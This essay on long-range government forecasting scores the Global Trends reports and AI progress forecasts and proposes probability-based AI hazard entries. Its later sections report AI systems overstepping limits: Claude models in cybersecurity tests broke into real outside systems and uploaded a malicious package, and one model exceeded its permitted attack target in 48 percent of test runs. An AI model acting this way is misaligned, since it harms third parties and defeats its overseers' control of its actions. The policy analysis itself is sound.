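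In the study, averaging the participants' probabilities also gave better forecasts than most of the individuals had made, and the benefit was largest at 25 years. The council consults far more people than Tetlock did, but it merges their views into prose, which can't be averaged. It could therefore ask each specialist for a probability before the workshop discussion begins, which would take almost no extra effort.

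Participants who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance of happening in the first five years usually raised their estimates for later dates by too little. If an event has a 10 percent chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The council never said whether the shocks in its boxes were unlikely in any given year or over the whole period, so a reader could easily make the same mistake with them.

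A good score is most misleading when the forecasts are about rare catastrophes. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat by 2007 at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had been. Nobody can tell from a single run of history which group's estimate was closer to the true probability.

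Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. If the event happens, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe 1 percent, another gives it 10 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the person who said 1 percent gets twice the penalty. The logarithmic score would be the better rule for the low-probability shocks in Global Trends, if the council gave them probabilities.

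### Technology forecasts

Studies of old technology forecasts cover the right time horizon, but the forecasts lack stated probabilities. Carie Mullins reviewed hundreds of such forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. Forecasts for the near future came true more often than distant ones, and those that extended numerical trends did better than those that relied on expert opinion. Similarly, a simple trend predicted the world population in 2015 better than the council did. Extending the trend would not have predicted the shale oil boom, because American oil production had been falling for decades before it.

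In a closer comparison published in 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory asked experts to grade forecasts that military writers had made in the 1990s about the technology of 2020. Overall accuracy was high, and much better for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as new weapons and vehicles. The council's record has a similar pattern, since it forecast hand-held internet well and fuel from methane hydrates badly.

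The high marks need some caution because the appraisers were open to hindsight bias and had no baseline to show which forecasts were already obvious in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti also graded mainly whether the technology arrived, not how it affected governments and workers. The council did reasonably well at predicting arrival, but its worst mistakes were about those effects.

### The case for putting numbers in Global Trends

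Horowitz and Tetlock complained mainly that nobody could learn from the series. They counted 220 uses of "could" in GT 2025 and 110 in GT 2020. When readers are asked what probability "could" means, their answers range from almost zero to more than 50 percent, so they can't tell from the word how uncertain the council was. They also objected that the list of discontinuities in GT 2015 let the council claim to have predicted almost anything.

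They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance when forecasting 15 to 20 years ahead. They also credited the council with consulting widely and not padding its record with safe predictions, such as continued peace between France and Germany. Tetlock's 25-year results have since suggested that their doubt was slightly too strong, at least for nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Tetlock proposed that the council state probabilities, collect them from individuals so that it can average them, and name signposts, which are early events that would show which scenario was becoming more likely. They expected agencies to resist because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 75 percent will see the less likely outcome a quarter of the time, and a hostile congressional committee could treat each case as a failure. They suggested keeping the scores classified if necessary.

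In *Keeping Score* (2021), Horowitz and several colleagues at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, extended the idea to the whole government, proposing that agencies collect numerical forecasts from many people, combine them and record how they turned out. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) advised on how to introduce this. American intelligence agencies had already run an internal prediction market, where officials bet on events, for about ten years before letting it close in 2020. The technique already worked, so the proposal's main obstacle may be persuading officials to use the numbers.

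GT 2015's judgment on anti-American terrorism shows what the change would involve. The council expected more attacks on US military and diplomatic facilities abroad, and thought they were likely to spread to American companies and citizens. Written as questions on 1 January 2001, that judgment might have read as follows.

| Question | Council | Baseline | Outcome | Council's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
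|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an attack on a US embassy or consulate kill at least 10 people by the end of 2005? | 90% | 53% | Yes (Karachi, June 2002) | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Will an attack on a US base or warship abroad, in a country where the United States is not at war, kill at least 10 American troops by the end of 2010? | 90% | 78% | No | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Will a single terrorist attack kill at least 100 American civilians anywhere by the end of 2015? | 70% | 78% | Yes (11 September 2001) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
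| Average | | | | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The council's probabilities are assumed to be 90 percent for a plain "will" and 70 percent for "likely". The baseline is calculated from the previous 20 years with the same formula as for pandemics. That period included three attacks of the first kind (Beirut in 1983 and 1984, and East Africa in 1998, counting the two embassy bombings on the same day as one). It also included three of the second (Beirut in 1983, Saudi Arabia in 1996, and the USS Cole in 2000) and two of the third (Lockerbie in 1988 and Oklahoma City in 1995).

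The council and the baseline score almost the same, and both do worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent every time would score. The second question causes this result, and its answer depends on the clause excluding countries at war. Without that clause, the December 2004 suicide bombing that killed 14 American soldiers in a dining tent at a base in Mosul, Iraq, would count, and the council's average would fall to 0.04, against 0.11 for the baseline. The Karachi bomb killed about a dozen people, so a threshold of 20 deaths would have reversed the answer to the first question too.

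Three questions written with hindsight are weak evidence about the council's skill, but they show how its prose obscured the risk. The council's sentence about companies and citizens was much easier to skim than a number would have been. A reader in January 2001 who saw a 70 or 78 percent chance of an attack that would kill at least 100 American civilians might have asked what the government was doing about it.

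### Whether scenarios should be judged by accuracy

Defenders of Global Trends can reply that scoring misses the purpose of scenarios, which is to make officials consider futures they would otherwise ignore, and that a scenario can improve a decision even if it never happens. Bobby W. (2019) makes a version of this argument in *The Limits of Prediction*, published in the CIA's journal. He compares analysts to scouts, who can describe the opposing team but can't give the final score. He wants analysts to explain what drives a situation, how it might develop and which signs to watch for. He cites a 1983 intelligence review which found that the worst estimates had come from forecasting a single outcome based on conventional wisdom.

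*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), on the blog Duck of Minerva, was a response to Horowitz and Tetlock. The reviewer doubted that small gains in accuracy would improve national security, because governments react to forecasts and so change the future. The reviewer also thought precise numbers might give officials false confidence and lead them into unnecessary policies, but still wanted to keep reports like Global Trends because writing them forces analysts to spell out their assumptions about the present.

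The argument about false confidence is the weakest of these, because the plain "will" of GT 2015 conveys more confidence than "70 percent" would. The point about widening officials' thinking is better, but it is a claim about effects on people, which researchers can test.

Researchers have tested only a little whether scenarios improve decisions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong evidence that some tools improve people's understanding of the future, but also important gaps in the research. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had transport planners judge long-term investments before and after working through scenarios, and found that many moved towards more flexible options. This shows that scenarios can change decisions, but not that the new decisions were better, which would take years to find out.

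Scenarios can also do harm. Horowitz and Tetlock point to research in which people who generated more scenarios found more support for each one and judged it more likely. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to nearly 200 percent. An official who reads four vivid stories may therefore think all of them are likely. Even Bobby W. warns that a list of scenarios without relative probabilities or signposts will only confuse policymakers, and most of the scenarios in Global Trends came without probabilities.

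Nobody seems to have measured whether Global Trends improved any decision. Horowitz and Tetlock suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that producing the reports might make analysts better at short-range forecasting. The council could have tested this with little effort by comparing the later forecasts of analysts who had worked on an edition with those of similar colleagues who had not. Testing the effect on readers would be harder. One way would be to give the report to half the teams in a government planning exercise. Judges who did not know which teams had read it would then assess how well each plan coped with surprises.

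Scenarios and scored questions can also work together. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal by Tetlock and the researcher Peter Scoblic to write clusters of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would give early signs of which scenario is unfolding. During the pandemic, for example, one scenario had the disease lasting for years, and a useful question was whether people would be getting an effective vaccine by the following spring. CSET's *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's technology-policy centre, uses a similar method to break large subjects such as US-China tension into things that forecasters can measure.

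GT 2025 could have used this for its scenario of a conflict between China and India over resources. One question might have been whether fighting on their border would kill at least ten soldiers by the end of 2020. A clash in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers in June of that year. The clash was about territory, so it would have been weak evidence for a war over resources, and a good cluster would also have needed questions about oil and shipping. Choosing those questions takes the same judgment about causes as writing the scenario, and a high score on the cluster would not prove that its questions covered the right signs.

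## What government foresight can contribute to identifying AI hazards

Government foresight is probably most useful for identifying AI hazards that someone can already measure or describe, such as growing computing power or AI-assisted cyberattacks. It is less likely to catch sudden jumps in capability, because developers see those first, and it can do very little about hazards nobody has listed. Governments will also have to revise their forecasts far more often than every four years, the usual gap between editions of Global Trends.

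### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier geopolitical questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups had thought the AI results that followed were unlikely.

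| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

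If these probabilities are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so this is closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, sixty times the actual amount.

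Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median also showed no sign of beating the formula. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk. A government therefore can't use tournament scores to decide whose estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to believe.

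The institute later set up a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Seven months later the best score was 87 percent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath. Epoch AI had just corrected errors that had held earlier scores down, but AI still reached the forecast score years earlier than the median expert expected.

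The median panelist also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. That outcome is consistent with the forecast, though I doubt many panelists expected it so soon.

Panelists have revised their views only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert's rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work was 2050, which is 24 years away. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an old tendency to predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years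 away.

Writing questions that anyone can score was also difficult. The institute asked panelists whether the average panelist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and experts gave "rapid" 23 percent on average. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many people had probably misread this as a question about progress itself. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said the main findings were unaffected.

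Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest. Respondents mostly expected very rapid progress. The last column shows the error as a share of the actual change, the same measure used for the oil forecasts.

| Value at the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in change |
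|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +27% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −26% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −43% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −56% |
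| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | Over six times the actual rise |

The pattern resembles the council's record on technology. The council was better at predicting whether a technology would arrive than how it would affect the economy and politics. An outdated starting figure caused part of the revenue error. The correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion.

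### Measurable trends

Computing power is the nearest AI equivalent to population or oil demand because it is a physical quantity that people measure regularly. In GT 2015, the council's forecast of world population was less accurate than a simple extension of the trend, which suggests that forecasters should extend the trend in computing power and distrust more elaborate methods. The tournament results also support this approach.

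The analogy weakens because AI quantities grow much faster than population. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over the four years between editions, that rate multiplies capacity by 2^(48/7), or about 116. A forecaster who estimated nine months instead of seven would expect 2^(48/9), or about 40. A two-month error in the doubling time thus produces a roughly threefold error by the next edition, whereas the council's estimate of world population was off by 4 percent after fifteen years.

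A trend can also break, as the trend in oil demand did in 2008. Spending on AI construction and equipment made up about 0.8 percent of the US economy in early 2026, and a financial crash could cut it quickly. A government should probably publish two projections, one that assumes the boom continues and one that assumes a crash.

Government foresight should also track the cost of reaching a given level of capability, since falling costs put dangerous systems within reach of more people. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent.

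Test scores change faster still. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that mathematicians based on weeks of their own research, to the FrontierMath test. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026), puts the best score at launch at about 5 percent, and *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) puts it at 6.3 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a record of 13 percent after a run by GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent by March 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems then in the test.

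The early and late scores are not quite comparable because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If no model could have scored on those 19, the highest possible mark on the original test was 62 percent. The 6.3 percent at launch would then equal about 10 percent of the sound problems, and the 38 percent about 61. Even with this generous allowance, AI went from solving about a tenth of the sound problems to nearly all of them in fourteen months.

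If the council had started a report on AI when Epoch launched Tier 4 and taken as long as it did on GT 2015, the report would have come out after models had finished the test.

Faster methods also failed to predict this. According to QbitAI, Epoch once said on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. In about May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year. The corrections to the test explain part of that error.

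An indicator also stops being informative when scores reach the top, so somebody needs to have the next one ready. Epoch had its newer FrontierMath Erdős, which asks for complete machine-checked proofs of open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in September.

### Known hazards made worse

Specialists already worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a foresight office does not have to discover these hazards. The council was in a similar position in 2008, when it warned about pandemics without giving a probability. A foresight office could improve on that warning with little effort by including a probability in its own.

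The probabilities may still be inaccurate. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that most of the experts in a study of biological risk had expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test no earlier than 2030. AI had done it by early 2025. But the institute had also asked for conditional forecasts, and the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists. This is a good format for a hazard list because an official who sees the test result can switch to the higher figure immediately, even if the experts were wrong about the date.

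AI Digest's respondents had a mixed record on similar hazards. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk during 2025, 65 percent for the risk from models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as they would have scored by answering 50 percent each time.

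Forecasters can start an estimate of pandemic risk from the dates of earlier pandemics. They have no such record for biological attacks that depended on AI, so the 0.3 and 1.5 percent estimates are opinions based on little evidence, and a decade without an attack would barely test them.

Cyberattacks are easier to track. Epoch AI counts the software vulnerabilities that companies and researchers report, and it found a sharp increase in serious ones around late March 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of its Mythos model. It is unclear whether the increase means more danger, because defenders can repair flaws once they are reported. An office that wanted to assess the danger would need to count attacks or measure the time between a flaw's report and its repair.

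### Sudden jumps in capability

The council was worst at forecasting sudden changes, such as the financial crisis and the shale boom. Sudden changes in AI present another difficulty, because the evidence that one is coming is often private.

This happened to the expert panel in spring 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had occurred in less than three weeks.

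But Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos since late March. A model that doubled the public record already existed when the panelists began forecasting from that record. The jump therefore partly reflected a delay in reporting, and Anthropic could have forecast it because it already had the model.

The panel also expected progress to slow sharply. The median expert thought the 80 percent record would more than double in the rest of 2026, and then slightly more than double again, to eight hours, by about 2030. The panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but extending the trend would have given a much earlier date for eight hours.

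Some jumps in ability may surprise developers as well. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) describes reports of skills that appeared only once models passed a certain size. Experts disagreed about how many of those skills were really new, and the office concluded that detailed predictions would remain difficult as long as new abilities seemed to arise this way. Progress can also be uneven within one field. Epoch's researchers could not tell whether Mythos was ahead of the trend in finding software flaws, but they thought it was a big jump in exploiting them.

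A government that can't predict when AI capabilities will next jump can still decide in advance how it will respond when a test result passes a set threshold. This approach resembles the signposts that Horowitz and Tetlock recommended to the council. It works only if someone tests the model before release and has to report the result.

### Hazards nobody has listed

A list of AI hazards organized by today's products, such as chatbots and image generators, could leave a gap like the one in the council's technology shortlists, which covered AI only as a part of robots. A foresight office might do better to ask which general abilities are improving and who could misuse them, though this would reduce the chance of a gap without ruling it out.

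A foresight office can estimate what share of important AI incidents its list of hazards misses, even though nobody can assign a probability to a hazard that nobody has thought of. Each December, someone outside the office could name the year's ten most important AI incidents, and the office could check how many the previous year's list had covered. If three were missing, roughly 30 percent of the next year's incidents may be missing from the current list too. Ten incidents is a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but the office would at least have a number to improve. The list's entries would have to be specific, since one called "misuse" would cover almost anything.

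### The UK scenarios of 2023

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It started with five uncertainties, such as capability and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office cut these to 13 by removing the implausible ones, and experts voted for the final five.

The blog Stephen's Lighthouse summarizes the scenarios. In one, open access to powerful models brings breakthroughs and unexpected harms. In another, automation causes unemployment and a public backlash. In a third, weak regulation produces a "wild west" of misuse. In "Advanced AI on a knife's edge", a highly capable general AI brings prosperity and serious safety risks. In "AI disappoints", progress slows and the public loses interest.

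At the end of 2026, the world looks least like "AI disappoints" and probably most like "Advanced AI on a knife's edge", with four years to go. As with the council's scenarios, one match in a varied set is weak evidence of foresight. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* explains that the office deliberately left out any largely benign future. This makes sense for testing policies, but a reader who took the five scenarios as a sample of likely futures would be too pessimistic.

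The more definite statements in the government's 2023 papers are easier to check.

| Statement in 2023 | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Models will almost certainly become more capable over the next few years | They did, very quickly | Right, but easy |
| Open models will almost certainly improve behind the leading ones | The best open models are some months behind | Right, though the office gave no length for the gap |
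| Truly autonomous agents will need better planning, memory and self-correction | Agents complete software tasks that take people hours | Right, but undated |
| Future models might be able to tell testing from real use | Some models mistook real systems for a simulation | Relevant ability, unexpected failure |
| Catastrophic loss of control is "hypothetical and hotly disputed" | No catastrophe, but models have broken into real systems | Still disputed |

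The phrase in the last row comes from the government's discussion paper, as quoted in *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

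The British office deserves partial credit. In 2023 it wrote about models that people "inadequately controlled", and it listed the ability to recognize a test. But people who worry about that ability mostly fear a model that behaves well only while being tested, whereas in these cases the models treated the real world as a test. The summary of the 2023 paper does not mention safety tests as a source of harm, and I suspect a configuration error would have seemed too dull to use in a scenario.

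The office was also slow to publish. It released the full scenario report in April 2025, about a year and a half after the summit, although it had warned that parts might soon become dated. In June 2026 it replaced the scenarios. It kept nearly all the original uncertainties, apart from separating job losses from adoption, but entirely rewrote the supporting evidence. This suggests that an office should review its list of uncertainties every few years and its indicators every few months.

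The new report came out six weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, and it lists AI systems operating outside human control among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic progress. However, the office excluded estimates of likelihood from the report's scope. An official can't tell whether "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, has a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance, and those odds would justify very different budgets.

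In 2023 the British government paired its long-range scenarios with a short-range study. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes the study, which covers the security risks of generative AI up to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence. Since Global Trends ended, the United States has had only a short-range report, the Annual Threat Assessment, whose 2026 edition covers AI mainly for the year ahead.

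### A worked hazard entry

Suppose that on 8 May 2026 an office had written an entry on AI-assisted cyberattack, a hazard on the British list. The office is concerned that an AI agent could carry out a week-long intrusion for criminals with no human operator. As an early sign, the office would track METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which was then 3.1 hours, and ask whether it would reach 40 hours, a working week, by 31 December 2027.

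Doublings needed: log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7

If the horizon doubles every six months, it reaches 40 hours in about 22 months, in March 2028. The deadline is a little under 20 months away. To get a probability, the office also has to say how far it trusts its estimate. Suppose it expects the real time to fall within a factor of two of the estimate about two times in three. With a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance of meeting the deadline is

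P = Φ(log₂(t / m))

where t is the time until the deadline, m is the estimated time needed, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives Φ(−0.16), or 44 percent. If progress runs twice as fast, m halves, the logarithm rises by exactly 1, and the probability becomes Φ(0.84), or 80 percent.

| | As written | If progress runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 3 months |
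| Horizon reaches 40 hours | March 2028 | April 2027 |
| Probability by 31 December 2027 | 44% | 80% |
| Next review | 8 November 2026 | 8 August 2026 |
| Latest start for a defence that takes a year to build | March 2027 | April 2026, already past |

The last row matters most. For example, under the slower assumption the office has ten months to think before it must start replacing old hospital computers, but under the faster one that start date has already passed when it writes the entry.

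A pace twice as fast is not an extreme case. The British office cites METR figures showing that the horizon at 50 percent success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months.

The review should also have a rule for switching columns. The predicted horizon for 8 November is 6.2 hours under the slower assumption and 12.4 hours under the faster one. The office would switch to the right-hand column if the result were above about 8.8 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

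The indicator is imperfect because METR's tasks are software tasks, and the British office cautions that success on them does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere. A model might also reach 40 hours without any criminal using it this way, so the office would need another dated question about actual attacks, and that question would have no base rate.

### The case against the analogy

A critic could reasonably say that we can learn little about forecasting AI from the council's record, and that a government should simply ask the companies. AI developers know what their unreleased models can do, and they decide when to release them and with what safeguards. By contrast, when Global Trends forecast the world's population, no reader controlled its size and nobody had secret figures for it.

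Treverton thought that secret information helps only with the next year or two. An AI test like Tier 4 can become outdated within that time, so access to unreleased results may be more useful than even a large number of workshops.

The companies are not neutral sources, though, because they benefit when investors believe their models are powerful, as the British office pointed out in 2023. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. There is no sign that this access helped, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones OpenAI had not seen.

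AI developers can change the outcome being forecast, or even remove the measure used to score it. AI Digest's respondents gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast. A foresight office should choose indicators that an independent tester controls.

Developers can also fix a problem once they know about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Projecting that 48 percent rate forward would have been badly wrong, much as the council's forecast about AIDS in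 South Africa was when treatment became cheap. Forecasts of AI hazards should state what they assume about safeguards.

But this control has limits. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had reasons to keep their models out of other companies' systems, and all three failed to do so within a few months of one another. Developers also have little special knowledge of how governments, criminals and workers will respond to their products, and the council made its worst mistakes about technology when predicting such responses. Outside forecasters may add the most on these questions, even though their record on them is poor.
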